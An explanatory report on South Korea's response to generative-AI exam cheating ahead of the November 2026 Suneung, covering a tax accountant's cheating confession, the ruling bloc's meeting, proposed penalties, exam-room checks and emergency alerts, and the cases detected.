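# South Korea's ruling-bloc meeting on AI exam cheating, 18 November 2026

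## The exam and the cheating confession that led to the meeting

On 18 November 2026 the South Korean government and the ruling Democratic Party met at the National Assembly in Seoul and agreed on measures against AI-assisted cheating in exams. In such meetings, called *dangjeong* (party-government consultations), the ruling party and ministers settle policy, but the meetings have no power to make law. More than half a million people were due to sit the national college entrance exam the next day. Three days earlier, the top scorer in the national tax accountant exam had confessed to cheating with a miniature camera, a smartphone and generative AI.

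### The Suneung

The entrance exam is the College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT), which Koreans call the Suneung. It takes place on one day a year, which in 2026 was Thursday 19 November. Officially it was the exam for the 2027 academic year, when candidates hoped to start university, and Korean news reports usually call it the 2027 exam. The Korea Institute for Curriculum and Evaluation (KICE), a state-funded research body, writes and runs the exam under Education Ministry regulations. Proctors, most of them schoolteachers, supervise the rooms and corridors.

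고 (2026) reported in September, in *올해 수능에 N수생 20만명 몰렸다… 23년 만에 최대치*, that KICE had counted 551,864 registrations for the 2026 exam. About 196,000 came from repeat candidates, the most in 23 years and more than a third of the total. The exam was the last Suneung in the current format, as 오 (2026) pointed out in *N수생 20만 육박 '역대 최다'…영어 난이도 관심*, so anyone who fell short would have to prepare for a changed exam.

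Which university a person attends can affect job prospects, social standing and even marriage, according to ABC News' *AI cheating fears spook South Korea ahead of high-stakes college entrance exam* (2026). On exam day, offices and the stock market open late so that candidates can get through the traffic to some 1,300 test sites, and flights pause during the English listening section. Candidates who do badly have to wait a year to retake the exam. Places at the most sought-after universities are limited, so anyone who gets in by cheating takes a place from another candidate.

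### Smart glasses and the penalties before November

KICE already banned every electronic device from the exam rooms when the first warnings about smart glasses came in May 2026. These glasses have a built-in camera, microphone, speakers and generative AI. Proctors at the TOEIC, a commercial English test, caught one candidate wearing a pair on 10 May and another on 31 May. Foreign online shops sold the first candidate's model, and the second candidate's had not yet gone on sale in Korea.

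The Korea Times' *TOEIC takers caught using AI smart glasses during exams in Korea* (2026) called these the first such cases in the country. That is probably too strong, because Jung (2026), in *As AI glasses get harder to detect, universities scramble*, reports three other cases earlier in May, in the state certification exams for electrical and fire-protection engineers. The broadcaster KNN made the narrower claim that nobody had detected the glasses in a recognised language test before (박, 2026, *토익서 첫 AI 글라스 부정행위 적발…시험장 관리 강화 필요*).

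KICE said in June that the general ban on electronics already covered AI glasses and that it might add them to the list by name. The education authorities were also considering notices to candidates, training for proctors and detection equipment, according to 서울신문's *‘AI 글라스’ 커닝 비상… 수능 때 차단책 고심* (2026). Over the summer the Education Ministry instructed the regional education offices to class AI glasses as prohibited items in school exam rooms and to watch for suspicious behaviour. Jung, writing on 3 August, called the instruction recent but gave no date. It may well date from June or early July, since by then a pupil at one Seoul high school had heard the glasses listed among the banned items in an announcement before her end-of-term exams, according to 손's *18분 만에 수능 96점?* (2026).

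박 (2026) judged in *시험 중 안경다리 만지는 학생 주시하라?* that the education authorities still had no real answer with the Suneung three months away. The glasses were also becoming harder to recognise. The pair Samsung unveiled on 22 July had slim frames and looked much like ordinary spectacles.

In October the problem reached university admissions. Proctors caught candidates wearing smart glasses at the University of Seoul's essay exam on 3 October and at Yonsei University's a week later. The University of Seoul barred its candidate from its entrance exams for three years, while Yonsei failed its candidate. 박 (2026), in *연세대는 불합격, 시립대는 3년 박탈… 같은 'AI안경'인데 처벌은 제각각?*, asked why the same device should bring such different punishments and noted that detection at the Suneung would depend entirely on what proctors could see.

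KICE published its instructions for Suneung candidates on 15 October, and these set out the penalties as they stood before the November reforms. 박 (2026), in *'스마트 안경' 착용시 수능 무효...다음해 응시자격도 정지*, gives the details:

| What the candidate did | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Kept a smart device after the hand-in before the first paper, and wore it during the exam | Result void, and no Suneung the following year |
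| Brought a device in or had one on them, without wearing it | Result void |
| Refused to let a proctor check a device | KICE could treat it as serious misconduct |

The list of banned items explicitly included smart glasses for the first time. The legal basis was Article 19 of the ministry's regulation on running the Suneung. A union of secondary-school teachers launched a petition on the day the instructions came out, objecting that the exam placed too much of its burden and risk on individual teachers.

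The one-year ban for cheating on the Suneung was short for an exam on which so much depends, since a cheat missed just one further sitting. The TOEIC's organiser could exclude a cheat for up to five years, and the University of Seoul had just imposed a three-year ban. By 29 October the ministry planned to seek a change in the law to lengthen the Suneung ban to three years, and to file criminal complaints against candidates who cheated with smart glasses, according to 서울신문's *수능 때 스마트안경 쓰면 3년간 시험 못 본다* (2026). The plan for a longer ban lasted less than three weeks.

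### The tax accountant case

South Korea licenses tax accountants through a two-stage national exam. In 2026, candidates sat the multiple-choice stage in April and the written stage in July. The Human Resources Development Service of Korea, a public agency that runs many of the state's qualification exams, administered both stages.

The 34-year-old man who came first had answered 159 of the 160 first-stage questions correctly, for 397.5 points out of 400. He scored 100 out of 100 on the tax law paper, where the average was about 30. In the written stage he scored 663 out of 800, or almost 83 per cent, when just under 50 per cent was enough to pass.

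After the results came out, he posted his scores in an online community for tax accountants and claimed he had passed by studying alone. Readers there did not believe him. Jung (2026), in *Top tax accountant exam scorer admits to cheating using AI*, reported that tax accountants and tax lawyers called his first-stage score "close to impossible" and that many suspected smart glasses. He denied cheating. The suspicion spread so far that on 12 November the runner-up, whom nobody had shown to have done anything wrong, released a video of his own marks and study materials and said he hardly ever wore glasses (서, 2026, *'AI 안경' 논란에 카메라 켠 세무사 차석 합격자*).

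The exam agency looked into the allegations, and as late as 13 November it said that neither the running of the exam nor the marking data showed anything unusual. It had questioned the four proctors who were in the room with him over the two stages, and none recalled suspicious behaviour. He sat near the front both times, in the middle of the second row in April and in the middle of the front row in July, according to 이 (2026), in *세무사 수석, AI 이용 부정행위 자수⋯감독관 앞에서도 사용했다*.

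On Sunday 15 November, in a video on his lawyer's YouTube channel, he admitted cheating in both stages of the tax accountant exam. He also admitted using the same method in the first stage of the 2026 exam for certified public accountants, which nobody had been asking about. He said he had used a miniature camera, a smartphone and generative AI, but no smart glasses. He declined to explain further, so that others could not copy him. He said his business was failing, he wanted to make his parents proud after leaving a good job, and he was afraid because he did not know how many years it might take to get the licence. He had also given the Seoul police a written confession, and they were considering charges of obstructing official duties by deception, obstruction of business and fraud.

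Most of what the public knew that week therefore came from the man himself. When he appeared for questioning two days later, he did not say whether he had acted alone. The National Tax Service issued its official finding on 8 December, voiding his result and barring him from the exam for five years, according to The Korea Times' *NTS invalidates top scorer's tax accountant exam result for cheating* (2026).

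For families four days away from the Suneung, the worst part was how he had been discovered. His implausible marks and his decision to advertise them had exposed him, after supervision and the agency's review had both failed to catch him. Jung asked whether anyone would have noticed a cheat with less conspicuous scores or a lower profile. A Suneung candidate who wanted only to move up a little, among half a million others, would not stand out in this way.

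Anonymous posts soon added to the worry. One writer claimed to have cheated with AI in an earlier Suneung and won a place at a medical school. Another boasted of passing a civil service exam by not being greedy about the score. 김 (2026) reported both posts in *난 욕심 안 부리고 9급 합격, 좋긴 하더라"…너도 나도 AI 부정행위 자백?* and noted that nobody had established whether either writer was telling the truth. The posts are weak evidence that earlier exams were compromised, but they show what people were now ready to believe.

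The confession also upset the authorities' preparations. They had been preparing for smart glasses since May, and the Seoul education office had trained staff to look out for them as recently as 11 November, but the top scorer had used something else. Three days before the Suneung, the ministry had a plan for spotting smart glasses but was still working out how to detect miniature cameras, according to *South Korea races to curb AI cheating ahead of college entrance exam* (Lee, 2026).

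### From the confession to the eve of the meeting

Within a day, national politicians had taken over the matter from exam officials. President Lee Jae Myung's prime minister, Han Seong-sook (also spelled Han Sung-sook), led the government's response, and the education minister, Choi Kyo-jin, was responsible for the Suneung. Kim Min-seok chaired the Democratic Party. Korean political reporters use "ruling bloc" to mean the government, the presidential office and the Democratic Party acting together. Jang Dong-hyuk led the main opposition party, the People Power Party.

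- 15 November, morning: The top scorer confesses on YouTube.
- 15 November, later that day: The Seoul Metropolitan Police Agency opens a formal investigation.
- 15 November, evening: The exam agency apologises and promises to check all other state qualification exams for irregularities (김 (2026), in *'AI 부정행위' 세무사 수석, 합격 취소 추진⋯공단 "업무방해로 고소*).
- 16 November, morning: Prime Minister Han pledges "all national capabilities" against AI cheating and announces an interagency response team (The Korea Times' *PM vows to mobilize all national capabilities to prevent AI cheating* (2026)).
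- 16 November: Choi Kyo-jin rejects calls from some lawmakers to postpone the Suneung, saying a delay would disrupt students even more.
- 16 November: Education Ministry officials demonstrate smart glasses to reporters at the government complex in Sejong.
- 16 November, 5 pm: Vice Education Minister Choi Eun-ok meets the deputy heads of the regional education offices (장 (2026), in *수능 때 스마트기기 착용만 해도 무효 처리*).
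- 17 November, morning: The top scorer apologises in person as he arrives for police questioning (The Korea Times' *Top scorer of tax accountant exam apologizes for cheating before police questioning* (2026)).
- 17 November, by early evening: Prime Minister Han has announced a package of exam-security measures, with extra checks on candidates (CNA's *South Korea to check students after exam candidate used AI to cheat* (2026)) and a plan to raise the one-year ban to ten years (조 (2026), in *수능 중대 부정행위 10년 응시 제한⋯교육위 소위 통과*).

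## What the meeting of 18 November agreed

The ruling bloc met on the morning of Wednesday 18 November. The day before, the prime minister had announced most of the measures it discussed, including the extra proctors, the checks on candidates, the emergency alert to expose hidden phones and the plan for a ten-year ban. The meeting added a public commitment from the ruling party to change the law, two new bodies to continue the work after the exam, and an official answer to several ideas that President Lee Jae Myung had put forward on 17 November.

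### What a party-government consultation can do

A consultation cannot make law, but ministers can act on its agreements the same day if existing law gives them the power. The Education Ministry did not need a National Assembly vote to put more proctors in the corridors or have them check candidates' glasses more closely, so a meeting less than 24 hours before the exam could still have some effect on it.

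A new law takes much longer. Lawmakers or the government must introduce a bill. Government bills normally go through public notice and cabinet approval first, so ministers in a hurry tend to ask ruling-party lawmakers to introduce the bill instead. A standing committee examines the bill, usually in a subcommittee first, and the Legislation and Judiciary Committee checks its wording and its fit with other laws. Then the full Assembly votes, and the president promulgates the law.

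The ten-year ban had to go through the National Assembly. On the evening of the meeting, the news agency Newspim reported that Democratic Party lawmakers had introduced several bills with heavier penalties for cheating, including one from Han Jeong-ae, the party's secretary-general. Six days later the party's floor leader, Han Byung-do, was still announcing committee dates, according to the news site iNews24. A committee passed the ban on 2 December, according to The Korea Herald's *Parliamentary committee passes bill imposing 10-yr ban for cheating* (2026). The candidates of 19 November therefore sat the exam under the old one-year ban. To cover them too, the ruling bloc needed to backdate the longer ban so that it applied to cheating committed before the Assembly passed the law.

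### Who met and what they said

*수능 D-1, 'AI 부정행위' 대응 총력전 …고위당정 추가 개최* (한, 2026), published on the news site Pressian, gives the fullest account of the meeting. Party chair Kim Min-seok, Prime Minister Han Seong-sook and Education Minister Choi Kyo-jin attended. A preview by the news agency Yonhap had also listed Han Byung-do and Choi In-ho, the president's senior secretary for political affairs, so the party, the government and the presidential office all planned to take part. The Democratic Party held no separate public leadership meeting that day and made the consultation its main message.

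President Lee was in Manila for a summit of Southeast Asian countries. *수능날 ‘위급 재난문자’ 최소 2차례 보낸다…시험 중에도 불시 발송* (박, 2026) reported that he had chaired an emergency video meeting about the Suneung from a hotel there the day before, and that the prime minister, the education minister and the interior minister were among those who took part. The ministers therefore came to the National Assembly with new instructions.

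In her opening remarks, the prime minister conceded that many people doubted the measures would work and feared they would only make candidates more anxious. She promised to enforce the ban on electronic devices, keep investigating after the exam and hold cheats criminally liable. She asked people across the country to accept the disturbance from the alerts as "unavoidable" for the sake of a fair exam (김 (2026), in *수능 당일 오전 8시30분 전국에 재난문자 1차 발송…한 총리 “불가피한 조치”*).

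According to iNews24, she asked the party for legislation to lengthen the ban to a maximum of ten years, and to "actively consider" backdating it to cover the next day's exam. Kim was firmer, saying the party would change the law and apply it from this year's Suneung, much as he had told his own lawmakers the day before. He also promised a legal basis for cancelling a cheat's university admission and for criminal penalties when the cheating came to light after the exam. He promised firm action against people who invented or spread false information that caused needless alarm, but proposed no specific measure.

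Three officials briefed the press afterwards. Park Sung-joon spoke for the Democratic Party as its chief spokesperson. Lim Ki-keun spoke for the government as head of the Office for Government Policy Coordination, which coordinates the ministries for the prime minister. Lee Hye-sook, who runs higher and lifelong education policy at the Education Ministry, took questions about backdating, students and proctors.

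Park said the party had asked for thorough checks before the exam, tighter supervision in the exam rooms and no leniency for cheats. The government replied that it would check all candidates for smart glasses, miniature cameras and similar devices, keep bags in the corridors and add about 8,400 supervisory staff. There is little sign that the two sides bargained. The party had largely asked for what the government had already ordered, and the meeting let both say so in public on the eve of the exam. A day before the meeting, the prime minister had told the cabinet that proctors would inspect every candidate's glasses and watch and look closely at collars, sleeves and buttons, iNews24 reported. Son (2026), in the Korea Herald article *Last-minute crackdown on AI cheating tests ruling bloc*, also listed the 8,400 proctors among Tuesday's measures.

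### Orders, promised laws and ideas under review

Some of the measures were ready for the next morning, and others were barely more than suggestions. After the meeting they stood as follows:

| Kind | Measure | Position on 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| Order of 17 November | Inspection of every candidate's glasses and watch, and of collars, sleeves and buttons | Ready for exam day |
| Order of 17 November | About 8,400 more proctors | Ready for exam day |
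| Order of 17 November | Metal detectors and similar devices | Proctors could use them |
| Order of 17 November | Limits on public Wi-Fi near test sites | Ready for exam day |
| Order of 17 November, extended on 18 November | Emergency alerts to expose hidden phones | One at 8:30 am and at least one more without warning |
| Order | Bags kept in the corridors | Part of the government's answer to the party |
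| Voluntary cooperation, announced on 17 November | Work with AI and telecoms companies | No new legal duty on the companies yet |
| Mixed: order and promised law | Criminal liability for cheats | Complaints to the police possible at once; Kim promised a further legal basis |
| Mixed: order and promised law | Legal protection for proctors | Insurance and legal help promised; exemption from liability still to come |
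| New administrative step | Government task force on the Suneung and all state exams | To start after the exam |
| New step within the party | Special committee against AI-assisted exam cheating | To support the government's work |
| Promised law | Ten-year ban in place of one year | Needed the Higher Education Act amendment |
| Promised law | Backdating to this year's exam | Needed the same amendment |
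| Mixed: promised law and existing university rules | Expulsion and limits on readmission | Ministry to work out a legal basis with the Assembly |
| Promised law, in the weakest terms | AI-records duty | Government to "actively review and pursue" it |
| Under review | Reward for informants, at least 100 million won per report | "Actively" under review |
| Under review | Extra exam time after a disruptive alert | Ministry still reviewing it |

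The government could provide only part of the protection for proctors on its own authority. Lee Hye-sook said that liability insurance would keep proctors from having to pay and that the state would provide lawyers until the end of any lawsuit. A ministry can arrange all of that with its own money, and the government had announced the legal help the day before. But a ministry cannot order a candidate not to sue, so exempting proctors from liability would require a law.

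Expulsion was similar. Lee Hye-sook pointed out that universities could already discipline a student who caused a public scandal, if their own rules allowed it. The ministry wanted a basis in law so that the penalty would work in practice. On backdating, she said that spelling out exactly whom the law covered would "considerably" reduce the risk of breaching the constitution. Some risk would remain, which Kim's promise had not mentioned.

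The original plan was to send a single alert before the first paper. On the night of 17 November, the president wrote on X that he had told officials to consider sending more during the exam. At 9:42 the next morning, iNews24 reported that this was still under review. By 10:40, 박 was reporting that the Education Ministry and the Interior Ministry had decided to send at least two alerts, the second at a time they would not announce.

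Lee had also considered the candidates whom a ringing phone would disturb. He wrote that if proctors had to deal with a cheat during a paper, the others in the room might get the lost time back at the end, and he expected the interruption to last two or three minutes (The Hankyoreh). Asked about this idea after the meeting, Lee Hye-sook said only that the ministry was reviewing it. The ministries had decided to send alerts during the papers but had not yet decided whether to make up for any lost time.

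The idea of rewarding informants also came from the president, who had told officials to consider paying at least 100 million won for each report of cheating with high-tech equipment. Park said the ruling bloc would "actively review" the reward, but gave no amount or date.

### Where the press accounts differ

Son called the measures "improvised". That description fits the ideas the president had floated the day before, but it fits the longer ban less well, because the Education Ministry had been planning a longer ban since October, though one of three years rather than ten.

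The accounts differ most on the AI-records duty, a proposal to require AI companies to give the government records of suspected requests for exam answers. 한 wrote that the ruling bloc had decided to make it law, while Son wrote that the bloc "was considering introducing bills". 한 and iNews24 quote Lim, in nearly the same words, as saying the government would "actively review and pursue" legislation. Lim was speaking for the government, so his wording is the best guide. It is slightly weaker than 한's "decided" and slightly stronger than Son's "considering". It expresses an intention to legislate, but "review" leaves open what the law would contain and perhaps whether there would be one.

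The two reporters also describe different records. In the Korean accounts, companies would have to hand over cases in which users had illicitly asked for answers to exam questions, whenever the government requested them. In Son's account, companies would have to disclose the responses their systems generated in suspected cases connected with this year's exam. A saved conversation would contain both the request and the response, but a legal requirement would still have to specify which of them companies must produce, and for which exams.

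Park said that four large technology companies had promised to cooperate actively if the government asked them for data. Son reported that four global firms were willing to cooperate "with the move", which could suggest that they supported the proposed law. Park's words, as 한 quotes them, do not imply that support, because a company can agree to answer requests and still object to a law that compels it to. Lim said only that the companies shared a basic understanding that nobody should use AI for illegal acts of this kind. Park and Lim declined to name the companies, so reporters could not ask the companies what they had agreed to.

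Reports differ in how soon they suggest the ten-year ban would apply. *당정 “수능서 AI커닝 시 형사 처벌, 입학 취소, 응시제한 10년* (배, 2026) reported that the ruling bloc had reaffirmed its intention to apply a "one strike and out" system, including a ban of up to ten years, immediately, starting with this year's exam. 서울신문 wrote that the Democratic Party would pursue legislation for a ban of up to ten years. Both are defensible, but the first alone could have led readers to think the new penalty would be in force the next morning. The second describes the legal position better, because a week later the president's chief of staff, Lim Kwang-hyun, was still telling officials to pursue the legislation (문, 2026, *임광현 "AI 활용 부정행위, 응시 제한 10년 입법 추진*).

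The length of the ban was not fully settled either. The prime minister had asked for a maximum of ten years, which would allow shorter bans in milder cases. In their reports on the briefing, 한 and iNews24 mention only an increase from one year to ten. According to 조, the Assembly's education subcommittee later chose a fixed ten years, but only for serious cheating.

It was also unclear what would happen to cheats at university. Kim spoke of cancelling their admission, while in accounts of the briefing the penalties are expulsion and limits on readmission. Reporters also differ on who would be affected. iNews24 describes people who cheated in the Suneung, got into a university and were found out later. 한 describes repeat candidates, including students who resit the exam while enrolled at a university. A student who entered one university honestly, then cheated to try to move to a better one,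 would be in 한's group but not iNews24's.

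## Checks in the exam rooms

Under the new policy, candidates went through a series of checks on 19 November. Nearly all of these came from the package that Prime Minister Han had announced on the afternoon of 17 November, which left the Education Ministry and the test sites one full day to prepare.

### Extra staff

About 75,000 proctors were already going to supervise the exam. The package added 8,400 people: 1,800 smart-device specialists and 6,600 corridor monitors, according to The Korea Times' *PM announces package of measures to prevent cheating on college entrance exam* (2026). Spread evenly over 1,312 test sites, that is about five corridor monitors and 1.4 specialists per site, alongside some 57 ordinary proctors. An average site had about 420 registered candidates, or roughly 300 per specialist, so ordinary proctors had to do most of the inspecting.

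The number of specialists may also have grown less than the announcement suggested. A week before the exam, Jung (2026) reported in *AI smart glasses test Korea's ability to prevent CSAT cheating* that the ministry already planned to post one person at each of the 1,312 sites to identify smart glasses. If the 1,800 specialists include these people, the package added only about 490, or a little over one for every three sites.

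### Handing in devices

Candidates could not keep mobile phones, smart glasses, smartwatches, smart rings, miniature cameras, camera pens, wireless earphones or electronic watches. Anyone who brought one had to switch it off and give it to a proctor before the first paper. After that, possessing one counted as cheating, even if the candidate never used it.

Requiring candidates to hand in their devices cannot expose someone who keeps one. It does make the proctor's job easier, because a proctor who finds a phone does not have to prove what the candidate did with it. But it also treats careless candidates the same as dishonest ones. 박 reported in The Hankyoreh that the government intended to count even a phone left in a bag as cheating and to bar its owner from the remaining papers.

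### Glasses, clothing and pencils

Under the plan Jung described, proctors would have asked only candidates they suspected to take off their glasses. The package extended the inspection to every candidate. Candidates put their glasses on the desk before the first paper, and proctors kept watching for smart glasses throughout the day, according to Kim (2026), in *Glasses and shirt buttons will be examined to stop cheating*.

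A proctor holding a pair of glasses has a fair chance of noticing a camera lens in the frame or unusually thick arms, but is much less likely to spot newer models that look like ordinary spectacles. In late October the Korean Teachers and Education Workers Union surveyed 2,716 secondary-school teachers, and 82 per cent said smart glasses were hard to identify under the existing procedures (유, 2026, *교사 82% "스마트안경 식별 어려워"…수능 감독 민원·문책 우려*). The ministry later decided to inspect every pair, but the inspections still relied on teachers to identify the devices by eye.

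Han advised candidates to avoid clothes with buttons, and proctors covered any buttons with stickers in case one contained a camera. The stickers required less judgement, because they worked even if the proctor didn't know what such a camera looked like. They didn't block cameras anywhere else, so proctors still had to look over collars and sleeves.

The day before the exam, the authorities also changed the rules so that candidates could write only with graphite pencils. These measures were based on the idea that even an advanced device needs a camera to read the question paper, as Education Ministry officials had said at their briefing on 16 November. If proctors could find or cover the camera, they would not need to know which AI system the device was using.

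### Bags, searches and metal detectors

Bags stayed in the corridors, out of the candidates' reach, where the extra proctors could listen for phones. Jang Dong-hyuk, the leader of the People Power Party, objected that proctors could not even check a bag without the candidate's consent, and that a body search was out of the question (iNews24). Keeping the bags outside partly avoided this problem, because proctors did not have to open them to keep them away from candidates. If an alarm sounded inside a bag, proctors also had a reason to question its owner.

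The ministry largely agreed with Jang on body searches. At the briefing of 16 November, a ministry official said that proctors had no way to search a candidate's body, the news agency Newsis reported. The ministry also said that searching people or their belongings needed a basis in law, and that it would have to decide what happened when somebody refused. KICE's instructions allowed refusal of a device check to be treated as serious misconduct, but they gave proctors no power to search.

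Time was another obstacle. Candidates had to be in their rooms by 8:10 am, and the largest sites had more than 500 of them. The official assumed each search would take one minute. At that rate, a site of that size would need more than eight hours, or 50 minutes with ten people searching at once. The official also worried about treating every candidate as a potential criminal, and pointed out that some wear medical devices or disability aids.

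The compromise was to let proctors use metal detectors, without a body search, on candidates who behaved suspiciously. But a detector reacts to a belt buckle as well as a camera. More importantly, proctors had to suspect a candidate before using one. The proctors in the tax accountant case had noticed nothing, so they probably would not have used a detector under this rule.

### Wi-Fi and mobile networks

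The government said it would block Wi-Fi inside test sites and public Wi-Fi near schools during the exam. A spokesperson for the People Power Party asked how this could prevent cheating when candidates could still connect through the mobile network. He wanted the government to check whether its measures worked instead of adding more.

He was right about the mobile network, and the ministry had already explained why it would leave that network on. Jamming drowns out radio signals so that phones lose their connection, and the ministry understood the Radio Waves Act to allow it only for national security. Many schools are right beside homes, and a jammer might stop a neighbour from calling an ambulance or a teacher from reporting an emergency in the school. When a reporter suggested changing the law, the official said this needed more thought and a lot of testing.

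Blocking Wi-Fi still had some value, because a device without its own mobile connection needs either Wi-Fi or a phone nearby, and the block removed the first option. It may also have made unauthorised networks easier to notice. Jung said the authorities did not plan to use radio-frequency detectors this year, but proctors recorded suspicious Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals on the day, and Wi-Fi detection exposed two candidates.

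### The emergency alert

South Korea normally reserves its highest level of emergency message for events such as war or a large earthquake. The government had never used it at the Suneung before. Phone users cannot opt out, and even a muted phone sounds an alarm at full volume for 10.5 seconds. The message went to everyone in the country with a working phone, including foreign residents and visitors, so that the alarm would reveal any phone still in a test site. The government warned the public beforehand on television and roadside signs, taking particular care to reach drivers.

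The alert could expose only phones that were switched on, and it could not directly reveal a camera, an earphone or a pair of glasses. 박 put the minimum volume at 40 decibels, about the level of a quiet library, so a proctor might not hear a phone deep inside a bag. Because everyone knew the alert would come at 8:30, a candidate could keep a hidden phone off until afterward. This is the best argument for the unannounced alerts President Lee asked for. Proctors did not catch the top scorer in the tax accountant exam, who had relied on a smartphone. If he had it with him in the room, an unexpected alert might have exposed it.

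In the event the government sent three alerts, as 김 (2026), in *삐~" 수능 재난문자에 49명 걸렸다…어떻게 되나*, reported:

- **8:30 am:** before the first paper, Korean.
- **Just after the third paper, English:** unannounced.
- **During the fourth paper:** also unannounced, while candidates were answering the Korean history questions.

Only the last alert went out during a paper. The government had promised to keep proctors' own phones from ringing and had insisted that the exam would run normally. At midday on exam day, Vice Education Minister Choi Eun-ok said she knew of no room that had started late because of the first alert (박, 2026, *교육부 "수능 위급재난문자 발송으로 스마트폰 미제출자 22명 적발*). Proctors waited until the first paper had ended to take the candidates whose phones had rung to the site's exam office, which probably spared the others in the room some disturbance.

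That briefing came too early to cover the alert in the fourth paper, which was the one most likely to disturb candidates. On the day before the exam, the ministry had been considering the president's idea of extra exam time, but neither 박's account of the midday briefing nor 김's of the evening one mentions any. The president was pleased with the public's reaction. According to the news site Wikitree, he told his aides on 20 November that he had expected people to be angry, but they had apparently found the alerts entertaining. He was speaking of the country as a whole, and candidates who were answering history questions at the time may have felt differently.

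### One day to prepare

On 16 November, before the prime minister's announcement, two national teachers' unions asked for procedures for devices other than smart glasses, and for more useful guidance than reminders to be vigilant, according to 최 (2026), in *'수능 D-3' 감독 교사들 "AI커닝, 구체적 지침 달라…시험제도 근본적 개선도 필요*. The same day, a lawmaker asked Education Minister Choi Kyo-jin whether he would be confident of catching a cheat himself. He replied that he probably could not, and mentioned his age, although he was asking teachers to do the same task. The Incheon teachers' union told him not to pass the responsibility on to proctors and asked for specialist detection equipment instead (the news site Insight).

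The extra staff were taking emergency training by video call on 18 November while the ruling bloc was meeting. Wikitree described serious confusion in schools that day and said the authorities had even asked a teacher on leave after a grandmother's death to supervise. Lee and Park (2026), in *Blame game erupts over last-minute Suneung checks*, found teachers still wondering how to carry out the new checks on glasses and clothing.

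The government could have gained time by postponing the exam, as several well-known private tutors urged. The news agency News1 reported that the government discussed this, but the question papers were already on their way to the test sites and a delay would have upset the whole admissions timetable. Keeping the date left little time to prepare. The ministry would have had more time if it had settled on the extra checks in October, when it already knew about smart glasses at two universities' exams.

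Three surveys after the exam give an idea of how the day felt to teachers:

| Reported by | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 이데일리's *화장실도 못 가”…수능감독 교사 98% “3교시 이상 감독* (2026) | Teachers who had supervised | 98% supervised three or more papers; over 87% had too little time to prepare |
| 황 (2026), in *수능 감독교사 95% "부담 늘었다"…"국가가 부정행위 대응 책임져야* | Teachers, surveyed by the Korean Federation of Teachers Unions | 95% said the smart-device instructions had added to their burden |
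| 이 (2026), in *경기 수능 감독교사 93.4% “극심한 부담·혼란* | 332 exam staff in Gyeonggi Province, surveyed by a union branch | 93.4% reported extreme burden and confusion |

The exact percentages deserve some caution, because teachers' organisations had been campaigning on this issue and unhappy members are more likely to answer such a survey. The complaint about preparation time is still easy to believe, given the dates. Tiredness also makes cheating harder to detect, since a teacher supervising a third or fourth paper without time to go to the toilet is less likely to notice a small camera.

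Candidates feared both that others would cheat and that proctors would wrongly suspect them. A parent told Lee and Park that her daughter became very anxious when she heard how many thousands of miniature cameras shops had sold. Park (2026), in *Students resentful of chaos caused by AI cheating fears*, spoke to two candidates at a Seoul test site who normally wore horn-rimmed glasses. Shin Ha-seong had heard that others were switching to metal frames to avoid suspicion, and Yong Ye-jun complained that the rules had changed so often that he no longer knew what to pack. A third candidate, Hyun Bin, had followed the advice about buttons but doubted that the government had any real plan against AI.

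Shin thought the measures were insufficient and would have preferred a postponement, but he suspected that a week's delay without better measures would only have led more people to cheat. Democratic Party lawmaker Kim Moon-soo had said in the National Assembly that candidates might have to proctor one another.

For most candidates, a mistaken suspicion would mean losing a minute or two while a proctor looked at their glasses. The serious risk was that a proctor might wrongly send a candidate out. As a safeguard, the ministry would have a committee review each case and hear appeals before the results came out. A candidate it cleared would still have missed papers, and the next Suneung was a year away.

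### Protection for proctors

Proctors had reason to hesitate before accusing anyone. 서울신문 described parents who had protested alone outside or shouted abuse after a proctor caught their child. It also described lawsuits over a phone a proctor had found and over a proctor's remark about how a candidate was filling in a form. Choi Kyo-jin promised on 16 November to protect proctors who faced complaints or lawsuits. On the evening of the exam, his deputy went further and said the government would take full responsibility so that conscientious proctors would not suffer.

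The practical help for proctors was liability insurance and state-paid lawyers. 이데일리 reported cover of 200 million won for some 100,000 proctors, more than the 83,400 in the package, perhaps because the insurance also covered other exam staff. These measures removed most of the financial risk of a civil lawsuit, but a parent could still make a criminal complaint, and insurance would not remove all of a teacher's worries during a police investigation.

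A teacher in Yangju, north of Seoul, caught a girl with a smartphone hidden on her body during an end-of-term school exam. A parent accused the teacher of sexual harassment and child abuse. The police found no grounds for the accusation, but the local education office declined to treat the matter as a violation of the teacher's rights, Wikitree reported on 3 December. The promises to Suneung proctors would not have covered this teacher, who was doing much the same job.

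Jang raised a different objection, asking who would be responsible for the harm to a wrongly accused candidate if the minister planned to exempt proctors from liability. Proctors may let cheats go if they fear lawsuits, but may accuse candidates too quickly if they have nothing to fear. Having the state pay for proctors' honest mistakes is a sensible compromise because it leaves candidates someone to claim from, but the promise of insurance did not settle how they would obtain compensation. Financial News also asked whether the state could be liable if it failed to stop others from cheating.

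On 24 November the ministry set up a six-person team to investigate suspected cheating at the Suneung and support proctors, according to Newspim. The team's findings were to go into the plan for the 2027 exam. Six people may be enough to handle complaints from about a hundred cases, but would hardly be enough if the investigation of past cheating grew.

### What proctors found on the day

By the end of the fourth paper the ministry had counted 98 candidates with banned electronic devices. The next morning it raised the total to 111, as 고 (2026), in *교육부 "수능 전자기기 부정행위 총 111건 적발*, reported:

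| How the case came to light | 19 November, after the fourth paper | Final count, 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Alert at 8:30 am | 31 | 31 |
| Alert after English | 11 | 11 |
| Alert during Korean history | 7 | 12 |
| Other means, without use of the device | 44 | 52 |
| Use of a device during the exam | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **98** | **111** |

The alerts account for almost half of the cases. The two unannounced alerts exposed 23 phones that the 8:30 alarm had missed, either because they were off or nobody had heard them. That is a success for the president's idea. But the phones rang both in bags in the corridor and on candidates' bodies, and the ministry's figures do not separate the two. A candidate who forgot a phone in a bag broke the rules but could not have used it during a paper.

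In the five cases of use, one candidate in South Chungcheong Province had smart glasses, one in Gyeonggi had a miniature camera and wireless earphones, one in Seoul photographed the question paper with a phone, and two others, in Seoul and Gyeonggi, used phones in the toilets. The ministry classed the smart glasses as a device in use during the exam, so they had apparently passed the inspection at the desk. The candidate who photographed the paper may have intended to ask an AI system for answers or to send the photo to a friend. The distinction between possession and use is also unclear, since 김 describes the Gyeonggi candidate with the camera only as having had the equipment.

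The total of 111 is therefore a poor measure of AI cheating. It is about one in every 5,000 registered candidates, but it includes people who may never have meant to cheat and leaves out anyone whose equipment the proctors missed. The ministry was still working out what the devices were and how candidates had used them, according to *전자기기 관련 부정행위 적발 111건으로 늘어* (이, 2026). A low number could mean that the warnings had deterred cheats, or that the best-equipped ones had avoided detection.

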